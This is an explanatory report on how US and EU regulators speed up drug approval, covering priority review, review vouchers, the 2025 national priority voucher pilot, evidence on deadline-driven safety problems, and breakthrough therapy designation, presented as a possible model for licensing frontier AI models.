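# Expedited drug review as a model for faster licensing of frontier AI

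## How a drug is reviewed and where the time goes

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first convince a government regulator that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its known risks. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. Both agencies have faster routes for important medicines, which save time in different ways. Patients lose nothing when an application spends less time waiting for review, but they may lose a good deal when the regulator accepts weaker evidence.

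Governments that want to check AI systems before release face a similar problem with speed. Developers release new frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) every few months, while a standard drug review alone takes ten months. An agency that copied the ordinary drug timetable would still be reviewing one model when its developer had two or three newer ones ready. The United States currently relies on developers to volunteer their models for checking, but several bills in Congress would make review compulsory, so how fast a careful review can go has become a practical question.

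### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Researchers first test a drug in cell cultures and animals for basic signs of danger. This typically takes two to six and a half years, according to the MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. Before giving the drug to people, the company sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans. The agency has 30 days to object, which it rarely does.

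Human trials then run in three phases, and FDA's *Step 3* gives the typical size and length of each. Phase 1 tests how much of the drug the body tolerates, in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. It is still too small to prove a benefit, but researchers use the results to decide what to measure next. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and supplies most of the safety data, because rare or slow side effects show up only in large, long trials. About 70 per cent of drugs get past phase 1, 33 per cent of those get past phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder get past phase 3, so only 6 or 7 in every hundred drugs that enter human trials get past all three phases.

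The company next assembles its marketing application, the evidence it submits to get permission to sell the drug. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the application must include everything from the animal studies to the phase 3 results, along with the proposed labelling. The FDA has 60 days to check that the application is complete, and can refuse to review it if it is not. If the FDA accepts it, a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and a supervisor in each discipline checks their work. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data.

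Other inspectors visit the factory, because a drug made in small batches for trials may come out chemically different when the company scales up production. The FDA and the company also agree on the wording of the label, which tells doctors what the drug is for and how to use it. A senior official then approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which gives the reasons for not approving it. The company can fix the problems and apply again, ask for a hearing, or give up.

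The EMA does much the same work but stops the clock while the company answers questions. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, an assessment takes up to 210 "active" days, which exclude these pauses. Two teams assess the file independently, other experts criticise their reports, and by day 120 the agency's committee on human medicines sends the company a list of questions. Answering them usually takes three months. A second list, by day 180, usually adds another month. The committee adopts its opinion by day 210, which is about a year after the start when the pauses are included.

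The medicine cannot go on sale at that point because the Commission has yet to decide. EMA's *Introduction to the assessment of medicines in the European Union* puts that decision at day 277, 67 days later. In practice, this administrative step has taken between 33 and 198 days, according to EFPIA's *A once in a generation opportunity to optimise regulatory timelines*. At the top of that range, it takes nearly as long as the scientific assessment. EFPIA is the drug industry's European federation, so it has an interest in highlighting delays.

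### Why the United States set deadlines

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008), the median time from application to FDA decision was 29 months in 1987. Much of that was queue time, when an application waits and nobody works on it. *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, an official FDA history by Woodcock and Junod, describes applications that waited years for a first look and then sat untouched again while one group of reviewers waited for another.

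Companies added to the delays by filing early. They knew the agency would be slow, so they started the clock with applications that had blank pages for the results of unfinished studies. Halfway through the review, they would submit new studies for entirely new uses. One official recalled that such an application could easily take six or seven years. Meanwhile, the AIDS epidemic had made the harm caused by delay plain, as patients died while drugs awaited approval.

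The FDA said that it needed more reviewers, but Congress had not funded them. Budget officials had been suggesting since the 1950s that companies should pay. The FDA had long resisted, partly because it feared that the public would doubt the objectivity of an agency funded by the industry. The industry also resisted because it expected the government to use the fees to reduce the federal deficit. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 broke the deadlock. Companies agreed to pay fees on condition that the money went to drug review and added to what Congress already provided. In exchange, the FDA accepted deadlines. The deal made financial sense for the companies, since the fee for a standard application was about $100,000 and the FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million.

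The industry now calls these deadlines goal dates. A goal date is the date by which the FDA has agreed to act on an application, whether by approving it or turning it down. Woodcock and Junod stress that the agency was careful to distinguish a deadline for a decision from a deadline for approval, which would have put pressure on reviewers to approve a drug whenever its review ran late. By 1997 the FDA was to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 per cent of priority applications, those for drugs that promised a significant improvement, within six.

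The goal started much lower, covering only 55 per cent of complete applications for fiscal 1994 in FDA's *Appendix A*. The negotiators deliberately set the early targets low because the agency first had to find offices, hire people and train them. New reviewers needed about two years to become productive, and the FDA complained that drug companies then began hiring them away at double the pay.

Congressional Research Service figures show that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 26.9 months in 1993 to 15.0 in 1997, and for priority drugs from 20.5 months to 6.4. Some of the drop presumably came from clearing the old backlog. Woodcock and Junod attribute most of the improvement to a doubled review staff and project managers who kept each application moving. The new rules also required companies to submit complete applications, and the FDA to reply with a complete list of faults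 instead of raising them one at a time. Congress renewed the law in 1997, and the goal for standard reviews dropped to ten months. The current version of the law runs to the end of fiscal 2027.

The bargain strained the agency. By 2002 reviewers were skipping training to meet the deadlines, and the FDA had let posts in other departments go unfilled. Critics also asked whether the FDA had become hasty, especially after the blood-pressure drug Posicor was withdrawn in 1998, less than a year after its launch, because of dangerous interactions with at least 25 other drugs. One withdrawal isn't enough to answer that question. Outside advisers had discussed some of Posicor's problems before the FDA approved it, so the agency had at least part of the evidence when it made its decision.

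### Where the time goes

The time a drug takes to reach patients is a sum with one subtraction:

*total time = producing the evidence + preparing the file + waiting + active assessment + answering questions + repeat rounds after a refusal − whatever overlaps*

The overlap comes off because some of the work runs side by side. Inspectors can be in the factory while statisticians check the trials.

Ozempic, Novo Nordisk's weekly injection for type 2 diabetes, is a good example because its review was ordinary. The FDA reviewed it on the standard track and approved it in the first round. The dates are also unusually reliable. US law lets a company recover some of the patent life it loses to testing and review, so the FDA checks the dates and publishes them in the Federal Register (2019), the US government's official gazette.

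Human trials could begin from 19 October 2008. The other milestones come from FDA's *Administrative and Correspondence Documents* on the drug. The company and FDA met at the end of phase 2 on 9 June 2010 and again on 2 August 2016 to discuss the coming application, which FDA received on 5 December 2016. Most of the drug's history, more than six years, passed between those two meetings.

The review then took a year. The FDA gave the company a mid-point report on 1 June 2017, cleared the factories on 23 July, and held a late-stage meeting on 19 September. A panel of outside advisers met on 18 October and voted 16 to 0 for approval. The final summary of the trial-site inspections followed on 13 November. On 30 November the agency was still sending changes to the wording on the carton, with a request for answers by noon the next day. It approved the drug on 5 December 2017, exactly on the goal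 date. (The year is longer than the ten-month goal because, as ProPharma's *What to Expect During the NDA Review Process* explains, the ten months for a drug with a new active ingredient start only after the 60-day filing check.)

By the FDA's count, Ozempic spent 2,970 days in human testing and 366 in review, so review took 11 per cent of the total. Including the typical two to six and a half years of earlier laboratory work lowers review's share to between 6 and 9 per cent. If the FDA had approved Ozempic on the day the application arrived, the drug would have reached the market a little over eight years after its first human trial, instead of a little over nine.

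Other drugs vary around that figure. The FDA has made comparable calculations for Mounjaro, another diabetes drug, for Korsuva, which treats itching in dialysis patients (Federal Register (2023)), and for Vyvgart, which treats a muscle-weakening disease (Federal Register (2024)).

| Drug | Days in testing | Days in review | Review as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korsuva | 4,381 | 244 | 5% |
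| Mounjaro | 1,967 | 241 | 11% |
| Ozempic | 2,970 | 366 | 11% |
| Vyvgart | 1,344 | 366 | 21% |

The reviews take either about eight months or about twelve, because the filing check adds about two months to goals of six and ten months. Testing time varies far more, by a factor of three. For a drug like Korsuva, the four months between the faster and slower goals are less than 3 per cent of the time the whole process takes.

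The testing period includes any time the company spent planning, writing up results or deciding whether to continue, and the notices do not separate this from time spent on the trials. The public milestones also do not show how many of Ozempic's 366 days were spent waiting in a queue.

Review work took up a good part of the year. Chong's *Cross-Discipline Team Leader Review*, the FDA's summary of the case, lists 26 team members. A two-year trial meant to rule out harm to the heart had unexpectedly found more complications of diabetic eye disease among patients on the drug. Novo Nordisk attributed this to the fall in blood sugar, which can worsen the eyes for a time before it helps them. Chong thought that this might not fully explain the increase. The agency consulted its own eye specialist and then the outside panel, and concluded that doctors could monitor and treat the problem. Extra staff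 could not have produced the finding sooner, because patients had to take the drug for long enough for the complications to appear.

### Three levers and a test

A regulator can speed up drug approval in three ways. It can cut queue time by hiring reviewers or by moving an important application to the front. It can lower the evidence requirement, which is what the company must show, and how firmly, for approval. Or it can change the sequencing, which is the order in which the company produces and submits evidence and the regulator assesses it, and how far these steps overlap. Changing the sequencing can save time without shortening any single task. For example, a reviewer can start on the animal studies while the last human trial is still running, but may have to redo the work if later results call it into question.

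As the table shows, relaxing the evidence requirement can save by far the most time. A regulator can save years by accepting a shorter trial, compared with months by clearing its backlog. Shorter trials are therefore tempting, but they leave doctors and patients knowing less about the drug they are using.

Using the other savings well leads to a fourth, which is fewer repeat rounds of review. A goal date covers only one round, and a refusal starts another. In 2006 the median approval time for standard drugs was 13.0 months, against a goal of ten. In 2002 the median for priority drugs jumped to 19.1 months, though the goal was still six. That figure covers only eleven drugs, but repeat rounds are the most likely explanation, and they can clearly add more time than any deadline saves. Early advice to companies helps prevent them. John Jenkins, then head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said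 that close contact during development made a second round less likely, though "it's no guarantee".

The FDA has four fast routes for drugs that treat serious diseases, and it acknowledges in *Fast Track, Breakthrough Therapy, Accelerated Approval, Priority Review* that people confuse them because all their names imply speed. These routes, like proposals for faster AI licensing, differ in whether they change what the company must show or only when and how soon the regulator looks at it. Priority review, the six-month track, is the safe kind because it leaves the standard for approval and the quality of evidence unchanged, according to the FDA's *Priority Review*. Accelerated approval does change what the company must show, since it lets the FDA approve a drug based on a laboratory measurement that is likely to predict a benefit, before anyone has shown that benefit.

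It is easier to check whether an expedited route changes the evidence requirement than whether it changes how carefully reviewers work. An agency can keep the requirement word for word while its staff, short of time, read the file less closely. Even when the written requirement is unchanged, an assessment of the route should therefore include how its drugs fared once they were on sale.

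## Priority review: a shorter wait for the same evidence

Priority review commits the FDA to act on an application within six months instead of ten. The agency grants it to drugs that treat a serious condition and would be significantly safer or more effective than what doctors already use. It assigns the designation before its reviewers finish examining the evidence, so the company gets an earlier answer, which may still be a refusal.

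### Who qualifies

FDA's guidance for companies, *Expedited Programs for Serious Conditions* (2014), classes a condition as serious if it substantially affects a person's day-to-day functioning. A short illness that clears up by itself usually does not count, though the harm need not be permanent. Officials also consider how the disease affects survival and how likely it is to get worse without treatment.

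A drug can be a significant improvement because it works better than existing treatment or removes a side effect that limits how much treatment patients can take. It can also qualify if the company documents that patients take it more reliably and can expect their health to improve as a result. Evidence that the drug is safe and effective in a new group of patients counts too. The FDA generally wants a trial comparing the drug with existing treatment, but it will consider other evidence, including comparisons with the records of past patients.

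A company requests priority review when it submits the marketing application, and the FDA replies within 60 days. By then the main trials are over, so priority review cannot shorten them. The company also cannot count on the designation while it plans those trials, because the FDA compares the drug with the treatments available when the application arrives. A rival drug that reaches the market first can make the designation harder to get.

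Some applications get the six-month goal without passing this test. Congress has granted that goal to certain drugs against dangerous infections, to label changes that follow from studies in children, and to any application that comes with a priority review voucher.

### How the clock runs

As with Ozempic, the clock for a drug with a new active ingredient (a new molecular entity, in the FDA's terms) or a new biological product starts only after the 60-day filing check. If a company submits such an application on 1 January, the check ends around 1 March, and by then the company knows whether it has priority. The goal date is around 1 September with priority and around 1 January of the following year without it. For other applications, such as one for a new use of a drug already on sale, the clock starts on the day of receipt.

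The FDA introduced the later start in October 2012 as part of a five-year agreement with the industry, so anyone comparing newer reviews with older ones has to check when each count begins.

Priority review requires the same evidence as standard review, but the FDA says it gives the application more staff time and attention. The company also has to answer questions quickly. If inspectors visit the trial sites early, there is time to deal with what they find.

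Unless an agency has spare reviewers, speeding up one application delays others. Prioritizing one drug over others is easy to defend when it is the one patients need most, and the two criteria are meant to select such drugs.

A drug can also receive both priority review and accelerated approval. Accelerated approval is why some priority drugs reach patients on weaker evidence. Studies that compare the safety of expedited and ordinary drugs have to distinguish between the two programs.

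### Buying a place at the front

Few companies develop drugs for neglected tropical diseases, because the patients are poor. In 2007 Congress therefore began offering a priority review voucher to any company that won FDA approval for such a drug, and it later extended the offer to rare childhood diseases. The company can sell the voucher or use it to get priority review for a different drug. *The EMA as a potential driver of competitiveness of orphan medicines* lists the gene therapies Luxturna and Zolgensma among the products whose developers have earned vouchers.

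The drug that gets the faster review does not have to treat a serious condition or improve on existing treatments, so a company can use the faster review for a likely bestseller. In the early 1990s, the FDA estimated that each month of delay cost $10 million. At that rate, saving four months would be worth $40 million, and it would be worth far more for a drug with billions in annual sales.

The tropical-disease vouchers have a poor record of encouraging invention. *Priority without progress*, a study of all 14 vouchers awarded between 2007 and 2024, found that the median product had been approved or in use in a country with the disease 8.7 years before the FDA approved it. By the time of FDA approval, the median product had also been on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines for 5.2 years. Only eight of the 14 had passed prequalification, the WHO's quality check. In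 many cases the voucher rewarded a company for getting FDA approval for a treatment that doctors abroad already used.

Vouchers don't change the evidence required for approval, so they pose no direct threat to the patients who take the drug reviewed faster. But they mean the FDA no longer allocates its attention by medical need. Reviewers may have to hurry through an ordinary drug because its maker owns a voucher, while other work waits.

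### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 the FDA's then commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a much faster track. It aims for a decision in one to two months. These vouchers apply to one named product, and companies cannot sell them. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a product must serve at least one of five national priorities:

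- responding to a public health crisis
- delivering an innovative breakthrough therapy
- meeting a large unmet medical need
- moving drug development or manufacturing to the United States
- making medicines more affordable

The last two have no counterpart in the ordinary criteria. Making an antibiotic in Ohio does not make it more effective, though it may well matter in a shortage.

The company submits parts of its application early, and FDA staff ask for material before the application is complete. The review team then writes a recommendation and takes it to a council of senior officials from several disciplines. The FDA compares this meeting to a tumour board, where cancer specialists from different fields discuss a patient's treatment. The FDA centre responsible for the product still makes the final decision, and the legal standard for approval is the same as for any other drug.

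Much of the saving comes from starting early, so the headline figure is hard to compare with the length of an ordinary review. HHS's *FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors* (2025), a press release from the FDA's parent department, promised a decision one to two months after a complete application is filed. If reviewers have read half the material by then, a two-month review involves much more than two months of work. The *CNPV Dashboard* (2026), a tracker of the programme, counts the target from when the FDA accepts the application, which can add up to 60 days for the filing check. Eglovitch's *This Week at FDA* (2026) reported that people were already questioning Makary's claims about the programme's speed by March 2026, when the FDA invited public comment.

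The programme did produce fast approvals. The FDA issued the first nine vouchers in October 2025 and approved the first product, an antibiotic, that December. By 8 May 2026 it had approved seven. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the news agency Reuters, reports 12 approvals from 22 vouchers by mid-November. The approved products include a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, the first gene therapy for inherited hearing loss, and a cholesterol pill from Merck. For several drugs the programme saved eight months or more. An ordinary review takes ten to twelve months, so theirs took about two to four months at most.

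Refusals are harder to trace. Twelve approvals and the nine drugs still in the programme add up to 21, leaving one voucher unaccounted for. The FDA's programme page lists approvals by date, but not refusals or review times. Even a complete list would be weak evidence of whether the council was lenient, because the FDA picked some products that already looked strong. In December 2025, for example, it awarded a voucher on its own initiative because of good phase 3 results. A new dose of a familiar drug is also easier to assess than a new molecule.

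Critics disliked both the timetable and how the FDA chose the winners. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said that the one- to two-month timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Presumably he objected to the implication that reviewers waste the other eight months of a standard review. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, called the programme "shrouded in secrecy", and experts told BioSpace that they could not work out how the agency selected products (*9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*).

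The policy consultant Steven Grossman was more sympathetic. In BioSpace's *Wegovy, Casgevy Among Latest FDA Priority Review Voucher Recipients*, he said that the first nine vouchers redefined unmet medical need so that it no longer required a serious and life-threatening disease. He hoped the FDA could justify later vouchers without referring to separate talks about drug prices.

The department's press release listed lower prices as one ground for a voucher. Ten of the 22 voucher drugs belong to companies that made pricing deals with the White House, according to the consumer group CSPI (2026), though that count alone does not prove favouritism, since large companies have more drugs to enter. President Trump also ordered the FDA in April 2026 to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later the agency announced three.

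CSPI also objected that senior leaders, many of whom report directly to the commissioner, helped choose the voucher drugs and then took part in discussing their approval. This seems the most serious criticism. The reviewers write an independent recommendation, but they present it to superiors who have already singled the drug out as a national priority. A reviewer with doubts has to raise them at that meeting, with only weeks left in the review.

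Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had shelved the programme. The health department disputes this and says the FDA is refining the pilot after a public hearing in June. Career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine remaining drugs. The two most recent approvals did not go through the council. McGovern notes that one of them, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, moved at a speed typical of breakthrough cancer drugs under the FDA's existing procedures. Some of the programme's quick approvals might therefore have been quick without it.

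### What a deadline does to decisions

A deadline matters only when the work would otherwise take longer. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a dean who limits professors to 30 minutes per term paper. The limit doesn't affect a professor who usually takes 15 minutes, but one who usually takes an hour has to leave something out.

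Under the 1992 law, the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many goal dates. Once the agency had missed the date for an application, that application could no longer help it reach its 90 per cent target, so it had less reason to hurry. Anyone can also see a missed date the next morning, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to emerge.

Carpenter and colleagues tested whether deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions, using data on 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that it approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved that month, adjusting for staff numbers and differences between the largest companies.

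Among priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before deadlines were introduced, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. The drop after the deadline was uneven, as the likelihood of approval stayed high in the seventh and ninth months.

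Standard drugs are a better test because their deadline moved from twelve months to ten in 1997. The table shows the relative likelihood of approval in three months of the review.

| Month of review | No deadline (before 1993) | 12-month deadline (1993–97) | 10-month deadline (after 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak moved when the deadline did, and it is hard to think of another reason for the tenth month to stand out from 1997 onwards. The fall after the tenth month is less certain than the rise, because the difference between the tenth and eleventh months could be due to chance.

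### Safety after approval

Carpenter had already reported in 2008, with Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. They studied 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them in the last two months before the deadline. Fourteen of those 97, or 14 per cent, later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the rate for the other 216 was 3 per cent, or seven drugs.

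The FDA disputed the data. Its own database had different approval times, which could move drugs into or out of the two-month window. The agency also pointed out black-box warnings that the researchers had missed. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, rejected the idea that deadlines affected safety and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready.

Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had left out four or five warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's records. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. The gap shrank from more than fourfold to threefold. It also rested on roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few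 more corrections could have changed it noticeably.

The 2012 study was more careful. It covered 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006 and looked at each kind of safety problem separately. It adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of existing drugs for the same condition. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs. If 5 in 100 of the other drugs receive such a warning, about 15 in 100 would near the deadline. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are rare, so this figure probably depends on a handful of drugs. Safety alerts were also more common.

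*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., *JAMA*, 2017) found a similar pattern in later drugs. It followed 222 products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. About a third had at least one safety event, meaning a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Products approved close to their deadline had 1.9 times the rate of events, and those with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate. But products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had a lower rate, at 0.46 times.

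### Whether speed or the deadline is to blame

These studies bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that fast review makes drugs less safe. The other is that decisions get worse when many are made just before a deadline, however long the review has lasted.

The evidence favours the second claim. If speed itself did the damage, drugs reviewed in under 200 days should have more safety events than those reviewed for longer, but Downing and colleagues found that they had fewer. A priority drug that the FDA approved in the last weeks of a six-month clock in those years would count as both a fast review and a near-deadline approval. Multiplying the rate ratios for the two groups, 0.46 and 1.9, gives about 0.87, so the model predicts slightly fewer safety events for that drug than for one that took longer and faced no imminent deadline. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the deadline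 effect on warnings, withdrawals and alerts was much the same for priority and standard drugs. The four extra months of a standard review did not seem to protect a drug if the decision still came just before the deadline.

This does not make fast review safe in general. In those years the FDA had ten months to review a standard drug, so most reviews that ended within 200 days were of priority drugs approved in the first round. They may have been quick because the evidence was clear. Lavertu and Weimer found that the FDA approved drugs sooner when more of its outside advisers voted for them, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency's decisions. An equally short review might turn out much worse for a drug whose evidence was unclear.

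The same problem affects the deadline finding, but in the other direction. Easy cases finish early, so the drugs still under review in the last two months may be the ones with awkward side effects, which would cause trouble later with or without a deadline. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that had spent a similar time in review before 1992, and the result held. But this comparison is only partly reassuring, because the median application took 29 months in 1987. A drug that the FDA approved within twelve months was exceptionally quick for its time, and perhaps exceptionally straightforward. Carpenter accepted that nobody can identify a single drug for which two more months would have made the difference.

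A deadline could plausibly do harm, though, by rushing the end of a review. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the last stage, when the FDA and the company settle the label and the plan for managing risks. Their data on advisory committees suggest that deadlines cut this discussion short. In the Ozempic review, the FDA was still changing the wording on the carton five days before the goal date. If reviewers run out of time, they may be right to approve the drug but still leave an important warning off the label. The FDA then adds it a few years later, after doctors have been prescribing without it.

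If that explanation is right, a regulator could keep a short timetable and avoid some of the harm by protecting time for the final stage and letting reviewers run a few weeks over without a financial penalty. The FDA moved in this direction in 2008, when John Jenkins, who directed new drug reviews, authorised managers to miss a deadline if they needed to. Carpenter thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and pay for many more reviewers. But he and his colleagues acknowledged that deadlines may do more good than harm, because patients get useful drugs sooner.

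Reviews under the FDA's National Priority Voucher fall well outside the range of this evidence. When the whole review lasts two months, every approval falls within two months of the deadline. The first voucher drugs have been on sale for only a year, while the first safety event in Downing and colleagues' study came a median of 4.2 years after approval. At that pace, useful data on the voucher drugs will not be available until about 2030.

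## Breakthrough therapy designation: regulators involved during development

Congress created breakthrough therapy designation in 2012 to speed up drug development, since priority review cannot shorten the years of human trials. When a drug receives this status, FDA staff, including senior officials, closely advise the company while it plans and runs trials. The drug must meet the same legal standard for approval as any other.

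### Who qualifies

To qualify for the designation, a drug must be intended for a serious condition, and early results in patients must suggest that it may be a substantial improvement over available treatment. According to the FDA's guidance, these results usually come from phase 1 or phase 2 trials. They must cover enough patients to be credible, but the FDA does not expect them to be strong enough for approval.

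Officials judge whether an improvement is substantial by its size and its importance to patients. A cancer drug might qualify because it makes tumours disappear when existing drugs only shrink them. Another drug might qualify because it works as well as the usual treatment but avoids a serious side effect. The FDA prefers a direct comparison with existing treatment but will accept a comparison with past patients if the difference is large.

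For rare diseases, the FDA can grant the designation on very little evidence. *Decisions on Non-oncology Breakthrough Therapy Designation Requests in 2017–2019* examined 93 requests that the FDA granted for diseases other than cancer. For 71 of them, the company had at least one randomised trial, in which patients receive the drug or not by chance. But the evidence for one request, which concerned a very rare disease, included data on a single patient treated outside a trial and limited information about another.

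A request is typically 10 or 20 pages long, and the FDA replies within 60 days. By the end of 2022, companies had made 1,289 requests and the FDA had granted 506 (39 per cent), according to Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues (2023), in *Special FDA designations for drug development*.

The FDA can withdraw the designation if a larger trial shows a much smaller benefit, or if a rival drug is approved first and the designated drug no longer looks better than existing treatments. The agency first warns the company and lets it respond. A drug that loses the designation can still win approval.

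Fast track designation is older than breakthrough therapy designation, requires less evidence, and offers fewer benefits. The FDA began it in 1988 in response to the AIDS epidemic, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997, according to *Use of US Food and Drug Administration Expedited Drug Development*.

| | Fast track | Breakthrough therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Signs that the drug could meet an unmet need; early on, laboratory or animal data are enough | Early results in patients that suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatment |
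| Latest good time to apply | The meeting held shortly before the application | The meeting held at the end of phase 2 |
| Contact with the FDA | Frequent meetings | Frequent meetings, intensive guidance from as early as phase 1, and senior managers' involvement |
| Rolling submission (sending finished parts of the application early) | Possible | Possible |

### How early advice saves time

A company knows its drug better than the FDA does, but the FDA has seen many more applications. Its staff know which measurements and comparison groups have persuaded the agency before and where other companies have gone wrong. Without that knowledge, a company might spend three years on a trial and then learn that it measured the wrong outcome. A new trial would take far more time than priority review could save. If the company and the FDA agree early on which trials will count, this mistake is less likely,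 and so is a second round of review.

Advice can also shorten the trials themselves. The FDA may suggest enrolling the patients most likely to respond, or having an independent committee look at the data part-way through. It may let a company compare its drug with the records of past patients instead of recruiting a control group. Drugs with large effects benefit most because, as a rule of thumb, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. The guidance warns companies that leaving out a necessary study can delay or prevent approval.

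The FDA also promises what it calls organisational commitment, which means that senior managers and experienced reviewers take part. The agency may appoint a project lead to coordinate the doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists on the review team, which presumably spares the company from getting conflicting answers. Contact can be much less frequent in an ordinary programme; more than six years separated the two main meetings in Ozempic's development.

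If trials finish sooner, manufacturing can delay a drug's release, so the FDA tells companies to prepare for manufacturing earlier than usual. The agency may also decide, case by case, to let a company supply some manufacturing information after approval, such as updates on the drug's shelf life, which means a faster programme can reach the market with a less complete application.

All this takes senior officials' time, and Congress provided no extra money for it. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, say officials took the time from work other than new drug development, possibly including work on generic medicines and manufacturing problems.

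### From designation to approval: Keytruda

Merck's cancer drug pembrolizumab, sold as Keytruda, helps the immune system attack tumours. Merck began testing it in people in early 2011. In April 2013 the FDA gave it breakthrough designation for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, based on early results from that first trial.

Merck based its application on the phase 1 trial, which it kept expanding until more than 1,200 people had enrolled. It did not wait for results from the separate phase 2 and phase 3 melanoma trials it had already started. It began sending the FDA parts of the application in January 2014 and finished at the end of February. The FDA approved the drug on 4 September, almost eight weeks before the goal date of 28 October. Approval came 17 months after the designation and about three and a half years after the first human trial began, compared with just over nine years for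 Ozempic.

The designation was not the only reason Keytruda was approved quickly. Keytruda also had priority review and accelerated approval, and the FDA based its decision on how often tumours shrank in 173 patients, all of whom received the drug. Under ordinary evidence requirements, Merck would have had to wait for a trial comparing Keytruda with another treatment.

The FDA has encouraged other cancer companies to run "seamless" trials of this kind. Some patient advocates objected that these trials expose patients to more risk because they can expand rapidly on preliminary evidence. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *‘Breakthrough’ Program Generates Optimism — and Concerns*, the agency proposed to allow them only for breakthrough drugs, which its staff watch more closely.

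### How much time it saves

Breakthrough drugs reach the application stage sooner. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* covered 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time between the request to start human trials and the marketing application was 5.2 years for breakthrough drugs and 7.2 years for drugs in no expedited programme. The median for fast track drugs was 6.6 years, but the difference between that and 7.2 could be due to chance.

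The designation probably doesn't account for the whole two years, because the FDA picks drugs that already look unusually effective, and such drugs would likely have had shorter trials anyway. To measure its effect, researchers need to estimate how long the same drugs would have taken without it.

Chandra and colleagues did this by looking for drugs that would probably have received the designation if it had existed earlier. They started with 396 new drugs approved between 2006 and 2018, of which 60 had breakthrough status. They matched these 60 to 23 similar drugs from before the programme, using the type of molecule, the disease area, any boxed warning at approval, the kind of company and the other expedited programmes each drug had used. Drug development as a whole might have sped up or slowed down in the meantime, so they also matched 167 newer drugs without the designation to 109 earlier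 ones. They then compared the two changes:

*effect of designation = change from earlier lookalikes to breakthrough drugs − change from earlier lookalikes to other new drugs*

Breakthrough therapy designation cut the time from the start of phase 3 to the application by an estimated 23 per cent. The estimate was the same when counted from the start of phase 2. An alternative calculation put the saving after the start of phase 3 at 356 days, compared with an average duration of 1,458 days for all the drugs in the study. The designation had no detectable effect on the length of the FDA's review, which is consistent with early advice saving time before companies apply. The saving after the start of phase 3 was largest for companies with less experience of bringing drugs to market, presumably because they had the most to learn from the FDA.

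The researchers also ran the same test on fast track drugs, which get most of the same benefits but not the intensive guidance or the involvement of senior managers. Development of these drugs did not speed up after 2012, which makes it more likely that the guidance itself mattered. Chandra and colleagues kept the 23 per cent estimate when they published the paper in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2026.

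There are two reasons to be cautious about the 23 per cent figure. The matching did not directly include how well each drug worked in early trials, which is what the FDA looks at when it grants the designation. If the breakthrough drugs were more effective than the earlier drugs they were matched with, part of the time saved was due to their effectiveness rather than the designation. Ordinary drugs also took longer to develop after 2012 than before, so some of the 23 per cent reflects a slowdown that breakthrough drugs avoided.

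Stern (2024), one of the same researchers, instead used comparison drugs that FDA experts chose from approvals between 2006 and 2020. Drugs with the designation took 30 per cent less time to get from the end-of-phase-2 meeting to approval. Experts can consider things that a matching formula misses, including how promising a drug looked at the time. But they already knew how the drugs had turned out when they chose them, and they work for the agency that runs the programme.

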